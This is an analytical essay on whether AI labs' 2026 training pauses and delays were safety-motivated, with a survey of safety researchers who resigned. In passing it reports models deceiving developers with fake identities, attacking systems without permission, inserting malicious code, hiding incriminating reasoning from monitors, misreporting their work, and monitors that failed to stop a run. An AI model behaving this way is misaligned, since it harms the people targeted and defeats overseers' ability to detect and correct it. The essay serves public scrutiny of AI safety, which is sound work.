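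Critics say the measures are far too small for the danger Amodei himself describes. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

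Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. RogerDearnaley gives a numerical version of Anthropic's earlier argument against pausing alone. If a careful company has an 80% chance of developing AI safely and its rivals have a 60% chance, the careful company makes things worse by stopping alone. Even if this argument is right, it doesn't show that six weeks is the right length. It also depends on the company's own estimate of how much safer it is than its rivals, and the company has an obvious interest in overstating that difference.

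## How to tell whether safety was the reason

The companies gave most of the public reasons for the delays of 2026, and nearly every delay also has an explanation that has little to do with safety. The model may have performed worse than the company hoped, or the company may have run short of computing capacity. It may have wanted publicity, or investors' trust before a share sale. A government may have required the delay, or the company may have hoped its rivals would slow down too. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a company that gains from a delay may still have been worried about safety, so evidence of another motive rarely settles whether safety was a reason.

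### A disappointing model

A failed training run and one stopped for safety look the same to outsiders, because no model arrives in either case. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays a comment from someone online who wondered whether, after OpenAI's August pause, other labs would start using safety to explain training runs that had performed badly. Labs would have good reason to do so, because investors who hear that a run failed may doubt the company's researchers for years, whereas caution sounds temporary and responsible.

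This explanation doesn't fit Astra. OpenAI slowed work on the model in August, and in September it reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The explanation is more plausible for the largest planned RL run, which OpenAI kept on hold and published almost nothing about. That run had apparently not begun, but results from the smaller runs leading up to it might have been disappointing.

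GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge because OpenAI did not publish its scores. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI intends to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, so the company presumably did not consider the pretraining a failure. The two explanations also overlap, because a model that misreports its own work is both less safe and a worse product. A company could cancel such a model because customers would complain and still truthfully call this a safety decision.

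### A shortage of computing capacity

AI companies can use many of the same chips to train models and to serve customers, so pausing training or limiting a release can leave more chips available for other uses. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to only a few organisations. Semafor reported that the limited release would allow businesses to address vulnerabilities. But Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, writes that the limited release was meant to give OpenAI time to expand its capacity.

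A week later, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan, which costs $200 a month and allows 20 times as much use as the Plus plan. Existing subscribers kept their access. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, called demand for Astra "unprecedented" and said the $200 plan put the most strain on the company's systems. OpenAI didn't have enough computing capacity, even after expanding it from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025.

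So capacity was short in September, and this may well have influenced the staged release. The shortage is much weaker evidence about the August pause, which ended before Astra's launch created the demand. OpenAI has also been fairly open about running short. It gave the same reason in November 2023, when it halted sign-ups to the $20 Plus plan, and a company that readily blames demand has less need to invent a safety problem. However, admitting to too much demand is flattering, and it would be more embarrassing for a company to admit that it had too few chips to train its next model.

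The best argument against this explanation is that OpenAI's safeguards use computing power. Besides monitoring its internal work, OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers use the model with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". If the company had only wanted to save capacity, it would probably have left out this monitoring.

### Publicity and share sales

A safety delay suggests to customers and investors that the model is powerful and that responsible people are in charge of it. OpenAI and Anthropic had particular reason to make that impression in 2026, because both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

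OpenAI was also behind Anthropic in revenue, with $6.7 billion in the second quarter to Anthropic's more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% from the first quarter, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some of its shareholders were disappointed, according to 刘, and reports of this appeared just as OpenAI announced the pause. A cynic could conclude that OpenAI wanted an excuse for being behind.

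A pause in July or August cannot explain weak revenue from April to June, and training affects revenue only once the resulting model goes on sale. At most, OpenAI could have been preparing investors for slower progress later. Altman did say that the pause would affect more distant releases and that new models were still coming soon.

Jackson expected people to call OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a stunt. He argues that many people who work on AI really believe it is dangerous, and that OpenAI must have noticed that investors had been reacting badly to talk about safety. OpenAI also confirmed the cancellation the day before DevDay, its developer conference, and a company looking for good publicity would probably have chosen another week. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

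Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale in June and reportedly hoped for a valuation close to $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). It sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later, so the announcement cannot have helped to sell those shares. Anthropic's general reputation for caution may have helped, and restricting Mythos Preview in April had added to that reputation. Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had "recently" decided on the delay, which could mean before or after the listing.

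One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the November delay was "safety-washing", meaning a commercial decision presented as a safety measure. Another replied that Amodei had spoken so publicly that someone inside would expose a sham. A third thought Anthropic would not throw away people's trust for such a small gain. These are reasonable arguments against an outright lie, but they are weaker against a true statement about a delay that barely changed Anthropic's plans, because an employee would have nothing to expose. Anthropic might, for example, have spent those weeks improving its existing models anyway.

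### Pressure from government

On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that June had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the Anthropic and OpenAI cases and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

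A company could therefore present a delay as its own idea when an official had asked for it. The company would look responsible, and the government would not appear to be holding back American AI. The public could not easily find out whose idea it was, because by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

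There is little sign that officials asked for OpenAI's later delays. A White House official described the slowing of Astra as voluntary, and President Trump publicly opposed slowing down. Altman had discussed pacing with White House officials earlier in the summer, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, but that isn't evidence that they asked for anything. Even if they had, safety might still have been the reason. Officials may ask a company to hold back a model because they fear what it can do, in which case they made the decision, but for much the same reason.

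### The hope that rivals will slow down

Both chief executives have been open about this motive. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay that also calls for guardrails on AI (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and he hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's practices. According to Siddiqui, Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other labs, though he admitted the other labs could refuse.

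A company's hope that its rivals will also slow down is compatible with sincere concern, because anyone who fears a race should want everyone in it to slow down. But the hope also suits the company's interests. A company that has fallen behind gains if the leader waits, and the leader loses less by waiting if everyone else does too. One way to tell concern from self-interest is to see whether a company slows down without any assurance that its rivals will. OpenAI did so in August. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, after its models took unauthorised actions in tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) called Anthropic the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause. Neither company seems to have made its pause conditional on the other's.

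#### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). US antitrust law generally lets a company hold back its own product but forbids competitors to agree to hold back theirs. The case therefore depends largely on whether the executives made an agreement or only said similar things in public.

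Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The suit also makes announcements harder to interpret. Companies now have a legal reason to present any delay as entirely their own decision and to say little about what they hope rivals will do. An announcement that doesn't mention competitors is therefore only weak evidence that the company wasn't thinking about them.

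### Six questions to ask, in order

Several explanations usually fit, so it helps to start with what the company did and consider its motives later. An outsider can often answer the early questions below on the day of the announcement, but may have to wait months to answer the last one.

1. What exactly stopped, and what went on?
2. Did a rule that the company had already published require the delay?
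3. Did the company publish the failed test and its result?
4. What condition ends the delay, and who checks it?
5. What did the delay cost?
6. What had changed in the model that the company released afterwards?

**What stopped.** On 18 August, OpenAI said that its largest planned RL run was on hold. Nolan reports that OpenAI later told reporters it had begun training a new model, significantly more powerful than Astra, on 28 August. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because the new training may have been pretraining, which OpenAI had not said it was pausing. But anyone who had read only that OpenAI had "paused training" would have greatly overestimated how much it had slowed down.

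When a company delays a model under a rule it had already published, safety is less likely to be an invented excuse, because the company wrote the rule before knowing which model it would affect. Many sincere delays follow no published rule, but without one, the company's explanation depends more on the evidence it publishes about the model.

A published test result lets other people repeat the test, or at least argue about it, while a description such as "high levels of deception" gives them very little to check. 刘 reports that some users asked what evidence, beyond OpenAI's own judgement, they would ever see that the company had finished strengthening its safeguards.

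A useful condition for ending a delay names a test, the result required and someone outside the company who will confirm it. A date alone shows how long the company will wait but not whether it has fixed anything. In August, OpenAI did not answer questions about when its slowdown had begun or would end, according to a Guardian report relayed in NEXTA's *OpenAI slows down training after its AI carried out hack*.

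It is hard to explain a delay as publicity if it cost the company a lot of money, but a cheap delay fits almost any explanation. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack, or about 0.06% to 0.22% of its second-quarter revenue. The monitoring and lost training time presumably cost far more, but OpenAI gave no figure. The cost also depends on what the company would otherwise have had, so canceling a model that nobody would have bought is cheap.

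If a company delayed a model because of a fault, its next release should have less of that fault, preferably in tests the company did not design. Fazl Barez warns, in reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the problem.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. But on 28 September the UK AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, as Jackson describes. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that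 it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found its behaviour concerning because Astra was unsure and also attacked targets that it had described as real.

Both results can be right, because the institute gave Astra very different work. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which could reduce the number of flags even if the model behaved no better. Astra probably improved at ordinary coding tasks, but it is much less clear that OpenAI had corrected the kind of behaviour that led to the August pause, attacking real systems without permission.

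### The questions applied to five cases

| Question | GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI's August training pause, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic's November measures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped, and what went on? | Publication of the full model stopped; OpenAI released smaller versions | RL on the latest models meant for release stopped for two weeks, and the largest planned run stayed on hold; smaller training and product work went on | The release stopped; OpenAI kept the base model for later versions | General release stopped; selected organisations used the model | Pretraining of the next model and general release of new frontier models stopped; smaller-scale research and existing sales went on |
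| Did a published rule require it? | No | Not clearly; the rule on Critical models covered some of the Astra work | No; the framework sets no limit on deception | No; Anthropic had no threshold for hacking | No |
| Did the company publish the test and result? | Not in February; its partners' findings followed later | It published an account of the Hugging Face incident, and Astra's results at launch | Only the kinds of failure, without scores | In part; Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence | No; Anthropic said only that its filters fell short |
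| What ends it, and who checks? | OpenAI promised to discuss it again in six months and decided alone | Better safeguards and more evidence of alignment, as judged by OpenAI | Nothing, since OpenAI cancelled it; the successor faced an unpublished bar | Anthropic judged when a similar model was safe enough to sell | Progress on security and filters, as judged by Anthropic; outside evaluators may see some of it |
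| What did it cost? | Little revenue, since OpenAI had no commercial product | "Great cost", without a figure; monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for monitored work | An October launch; no figure | Nine weeks of general sales, and up to $100 million in free use | No figure in money; more than 100 staff moved to safety work |
| What changed in the later model? | Nothing; OpenAI released the same model with a detector | Fewer flags in OpenAI's simulation, but more attacks in the UK institute's | GPT-6.2 took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 but more often left out obstacles | Claude Fable 5 sends some requests to a weaker model | Too early to know |

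The case for safety as a main reason is strongest for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's August pause. Epoch AI's review supported Anthropic's view that Mythos was unusually good at turning flaws into attacks, and the model that Anthropic sold in June had a safeguard against that danger. Anthropic surely benefited from the publicity too. OpenAI could not have invented the problem behind its pause, because Hugging Face had reported the intrusion before OpenAI admitted its part in it. OpenAI's second pause suggests that the first was too short, but that is a separate matter from why it paused.

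The safety explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra is plausible, but almost all of the evidence comes from OpenAI. GPT-2 scores badly on nearly every question, partly because the questions depend on rules and products that did not exist in 2019. The November measures have the vaguest end conditions of the 2026 delays. They may prove the most costly, and the outcome should be easier to judge once Anthropic releases the next model.

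### What outsiders cannot settle

Good answers to all six questions would still leave the motive uncertain. A delay usually needs the support of several executives, and they may support it for different reasons. One may fear an accident while another welcomes more time to improve the product. In that case, the delay may have no single reason.

Outsiders also can't observe what the company would have done in slightly different circumstances. For example, no document about GPT-6.1 can show whether OpenAI would still have cancelled it if the company had been losing customers.

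The public cases also leave out delays that companies don't announce and delays that they consider but reject. If companies mainly announce the delays that make them look good, the public cases will make their decision-making look better than it is. Companies may also hide some delays that would reflect well on them, to keep competitors or investors from learning that they have fallen behind.

### The case for independent verification

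Company records contain much of the evidence that outsiders lack. An evaluator with access like an employee's could read the training logs to see whether a run had stopped and what the chips were doing instead, and could compare the test results with the announcement. Dated internal messages would be particularly useful. If staff reported the safety problem before anyone complained that the model was weak or the chips were scarce, safety was probably a real reason. If the problem first appears in the records after the company had already decided to delay, it was more likely a pretext.

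Companies have also given people reasons not to rely on company disclosures. Jackson writes that OpenAI seems to have waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He concludes that governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that governments should lead on regulation, and complained that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

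Amodei supports some of this. His November essay proposes laws on testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, and he notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's use of such evaluators. An evaluator can check a company's account without the power to overrule the company, so a company can accept verification and still reject Jackson's proposal. One reader took roughly this position on the release decision, commenting on Jackson's article that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it.

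Barez worries that companies could capture the verification process for their own benefit. Evaluators who need a company's permission for access may become reluctant to embarrass it, particularly if the company can choose someone else next time. A law that guaranteed access and let someone other than the company appoint the evaluators would reduce this problem.

Each outsider who can inspect unreleased models and their defences also adds to the security risk, because a thief might deceive or bribe them. Protection against theft was one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying its training run. Evaluators could work inside the company's own secure systems and remove nothing from them, but this would make it harder for them to publish evidence that others could check.

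Verification might also give companies a reason to keep delays quiet, if auditors came in only when a delay was announced. Giving evaluators permanent access would avoid this, because they would also see unannounced delays and the occasions when a company decided against delaying.

Governments may be no more open than companies. The US administration has forced a company to withdraw models while refusing to release information about its own testing framework. If the same officials verified delays in secret, the public would have to trust them as well as the company. The officials would need to publish at least what they checked and what they found.

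A delay made for safety reasons may still be too short. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had waited six weeks and used them for security work, but would need a view of how dangerous the next model will be to judge whether that was enough.

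## Who has left over safety, and what they said

Outsiders rarely see the company records that would settle many doubts about a delay. Former employees have seen some of them, and a few have publicly explained why they left. But people who leave safety jobs do not necessarily leave over safety. Some leave to found a company, and some praise their employer on the way out, so it helps to check what each person said.

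### Before 2024

In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, then its vice president of research, was leaving with several colleagues. They had worked on GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, and had seen the models improve quickly as OpenAI made them bigger. The group founded Anthropic in 2021 and has long pitched it as the more safety-minded company, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

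The founders made no public accusation when they left, and OpenAI wished them well. Amodei later explained that he saw little point in arguing with someone else's vision of how to build AI when he could pursue his own. He may have had serious worries about OpenAI, but his explanation includes no specific accusation that anyone could check. Several people who left OpenAI in 2024 joined the new company.

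Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, left Google in May 2023. He wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he no longer believed that general AI was decades away. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. But Hinton also said that Google had acted very responsibly, so his departure gives little reason to think badly of its safety culture.

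### OpenAI in 2024

William Saunders worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. He left in February 2024 after three years at the company. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* that Saunders had come to think the company was putting profit ahead of safety, and that he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI".

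Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left that April after losing confidence that the company would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He gave up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. He later founded the AI Futures Project, which estimated the effect of Anthropic's pretraining delay, so its forecasts come from a group whose founder already distrusted a leading AI developer.

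#### Sutskever and Leike

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. Sutskever was also a co-founder of the company, its chief scientist and a board member. Fortune (2024) reported that in November 2023 he led the board's push to fire Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid". Altman returned within days, and Sutskever resigned in May 2024.

Sutskever did not give safety concerns as his reason for leaving OpenAI, so his departure doesn't count as a public resignation over safety, though lists of safety resignations often include it. In his farewell message, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. His part in the failed attempt to remove Altman and the name of the company he founded next, Safe Superintelligence, both suggest that he did have concerns.

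Leike left the same week and was much more direct. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Lawfare, he also said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". He led the team and it had to ask for computing power, so he had direct knowledge of at least the compute problem. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for future models.

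Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and that the company was committed to doing it. He did not say whether safety had lost out to products. Leike joined Anthropic later that month. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and folded its work into broader research efforts.

#### The promised computing power

When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date on the team's work over four years. Press accounts often describe this as 20% of OpenAI's computing power, leaving out the cutoff date and the four-year period.

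The wording matters because OpenAI's computing capacity was growing so fast that a fifth of what it had in 2023 was only about 2% of what it had in 2025. The comparison is rough, since "secured" might have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Still, the company could have kept its literal promise while giving the team a small and shrinking share of the total.

OpenAI seems not to have kept even that commitment. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Fortune's sources, people familiar with the team, were anonymous, but Leike's complaint under his own name is consistent with their account. OpenAI had more than three of the four years left in which to deliver, but it closed the team after ten months. The remaining time would count in its defence only if the groups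 that took over the work also received the computing power, and OpenAI has published no figures showing that they did.

#### The rest of the safety staff

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left. Those who left included Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato and John Schulman, a co-founder of the company.

OpenAI lost a lot of expertise, but the people who left did not necessarily all share Kokotajlo's reasons. Schulman, who went to Anthropic, wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to technical work. He said explicitly that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not why he was leaving. He may have been polite after nearly nine years there, but his statement is better evidence of his motive than his inclusion on someone else's list.

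Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's leaders on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world wasn't ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He treated whether they were on track to be ready in time as a separate question, and left it more open.

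According to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*, Brundage also said he left because he lacked time for important research and found it hard to be impartial about people he worked with every day. He thought he could push more effectively for policy changes from outside, and wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute "robustly". OpenAI said it supported his decision. It disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved the staff elsewhere. Brundage later founded an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

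Steven Adler, who had led safety work on new products and longer-term risks, left OpenAI in November 2024 after four years. He announced his departure in January 2025 and described himself as "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. Adler called the race to AGI a very risky gamble and said no lab had a solution to alignment. He thought rivals who cut corners could make even a developer who wanted to be careful feel forced to speed up. The AI researcher Stuart Russell made a similar point to the Financial Times, calling it a race "towards the edge of a cliff", according to Fortune (2025).

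The people who left in 2024 disagreed about what was wrong. Leike thought OpenAI was neglecting safety work it could have done. Adler's main complaint applied to every company in the AI race, and giving OpenAI's safety teams more computing power would not have resolved it.

### February 2026: Sharma and Hitzig

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, published a resignation letter in the week of 9 February 2026. He warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, one of which was AI, and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026). He planned to study poetry and become "invisible".

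Sharma came closest to criticising Anthropic when he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.6 only days before, and some people online concluded that faster releases had come at the expense of safeguards, according to Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'*. Sharma's position would probably have let him see this if it had happened, but his letter did not allege it. Two other Anthropic researchers, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, had left the week before to start new ventures, so their departures don't support that conclusion.

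Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in The New York Times on 11 February. She objected to the advertising that OpenAI was just introducing in ChatGPT. Hitzig had spent two years helping to shape how the company built and priced its models.

Users have told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, creating what Hitzig called an "archive of human candor". OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and not let them influence answers. Hitzig doubted the promise would last, because a business that depends on advertising has strong reasons to weaken its own rules. She compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's. She was warning about the manipulation of users, a much smaller but much more definite danger than the ones that worried Leike or Adler.

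### Departures without an accusation

OpenAI lost several more senior safety staff that year. In February it disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist, according to The Next Web. Achiam left in July after nearly nine years at OpenAI. He told staff that no single incident had prompted his departure, and he planned to keep working on safe AI outside a major lab, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

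Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left in July, when OpenAI integrated safety work more closely with research. The company said this would give safety staff a more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left that summer without a public announcement, less than a year after joining, according to the Financial Times article *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

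None of these departures was clearly a public resignation over safety, but they raise doubts about continuity, since new leaders need time to learn what their predecessors knew. Gizmodo's list of departures goes back to Leike and includes Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health and left about a year after Brundage. But a headline about "another safety leader" leaving can make a dispute, a reorganisation and an ordinary career move look the same.

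Clear cases at other companies are harder to find. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left that February, but Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba wrote friendly farewells that raised no safety concerns, although Entrepreneur lists xAI among the companies whose staff were leaving with warnings. Meta's best-known departure was its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who left in late 2025. He wanted to pursue a different approach to AI and has long been sceptical of warnings about human extinction. Hinton's departure remains the most prominent from Google. The shortage of cases doesn't show that these companies are more careful, because the people who worry most about catastrophic risk may have preferred to work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

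### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, almost certainly on Tuesday 8 September 2026, because by Wednesday the Associated Press was describing how far his posts had spread overnight. The Associated Press report carried by MPR News also gives Tuesday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) gives "late Tuesday", but Nolan gives Monday 7 September.

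Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly" and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible as they were.

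Anthropic had used much the same argument in February to justify dropping its general commitment to pause. Coxon saw this argument as part of the problem. A company that believes it is the safest has a reason to keep going no matter how dangerous the work becomes, and its rivals may believe the same about themselves.

Coxon said that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He asked other researchers to consider taking the opportunity to call for different conditions. Neither company immediately answered requests for comment.

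In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) the day after the posts, Coxon said he had quit because of the pressure to win and the growing difficulty of monitoring models. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He described models' awareness of being tested as "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes became excessive inside Anthropic and helped to justify pushing ahead.

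When asked about Anthropic's conduct, though, Coxon said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, and said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He did not expose any hidden misconduct, although Axios' headline called him a whistleblower.

This seems to conflict with "neither company is acting responsibly", but the two statements are compatible if Coxon considers the race itself irresponsible, however carefully each company runs its tests. Someone who read only the posts could easily have believed that Coxon had watched Anthropic skip its safety checks, although he said the opposite.

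#### What Hubinger and Marks confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He said that he and others at the company "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

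Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said researchers had no reliable way to align their models, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Lichtenberg reports that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

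Hubinger and Marks were well placed to know these things. Both lead safety teams, and both still worked for the company that they said lacked a solution. Coxon's claim about what developers believe had been one departing employee's impression, but these two senior colleagues confirmed it under their own names. Hubinger's statement about the missing plan is probably the more important one, because Leike had moved to Anthropic in 2024 to continue the work that OpenAI's Superalignment team had begun, and more than two years later that work still hadn't produced a plan that Hubinger trusted.

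In the statements Nolan quotes, both men agree that the danger is real, but neither says that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly. Their agreement also doesn't make the 10% figure a measurement. Nolan compares it to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from AI. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. The survey set no deadline, whereas Hubinger gave more than 10% for a single decade, so he was considerably more pessimistic than the typical respondent even though the numbers are similar.

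### David Robinson

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. In three and a half years at the company, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* reports that he had advertised on X for a safety transparency editor as recently as 10 September, so he was apparently still building up the team a few weeks before the essay appeared.

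Robinson's work gave him an unusually broad view of the company's safety testing. Someone who oversees a system card has to learn what each testing team found and what the company is willing to publish. He had also helped write the rules that the tests were supposed to serve.

Robinson wrote that his colleagues were smart and hard-working and tried to make good choices, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He accepted that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but argued that the method guarantees periodic failures, which become more serious as the models become more capable.

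Iterative deployment is a reasonable approach because real users find problems that testers miss, and a company that waits for perfect knowledge may learn very little. It works only while the company can repair the damage from each failure. Robinson thought OpenAI was leaving the stage where it could do this, citing the Hugging Face incident.

#### The alarm and the missing experience

The essay also alleges, according to 华尔街见闻, that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face incident but they soon failed again. The monitoring system reportedly raised an alarm without shutting the model down, and staff stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

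This probably refers to the September incident that led to OpenAI's second training pause. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, the most serious cases should take no more than about an hour. If this was one of them, staff took at least two and a half times as long. The delay would also reflect worse on OpenAI's culture than the original break-in, because by September the company had a rule for this situation.

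Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, preventing a nuclear meltdown or helping a financial system grow without collapsing. He wanted AI companies to borrow more from such industries, which use several layers of protection so that one mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He also argued that developers need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and that they need it before they build significantly stronger systems. He expected the pressure for these changes to come from outside the companies, because staff who are always rushing to the next launch rarely get to consider large changes.

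OpenAI had already moved some way in this direction with its September proposal for safety cases. Robinson's complaint about experience also covers only the people he had met, and a company of thousands may employ others with the background he was looking for. But he oversaw the safety reports, so anyone he never came across can't have had much influence on those reports.

A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. The year's pauses partly support this. But Robinson's point was that the company kept having failures that made it stop, and the spokesperson did not address how often that happened or how long staff took to respond.

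A week later, Robinson repeated on NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). His essay had appeared two days after OpenAI parted ways with three other researchers, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Unlike Robinson, the three did not resign, and they dispute their dismissals (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

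### Which claims outsiders can check

Most of the leavers' claims belong to one of four kinds, which differ a great deal in how far anyone can test them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
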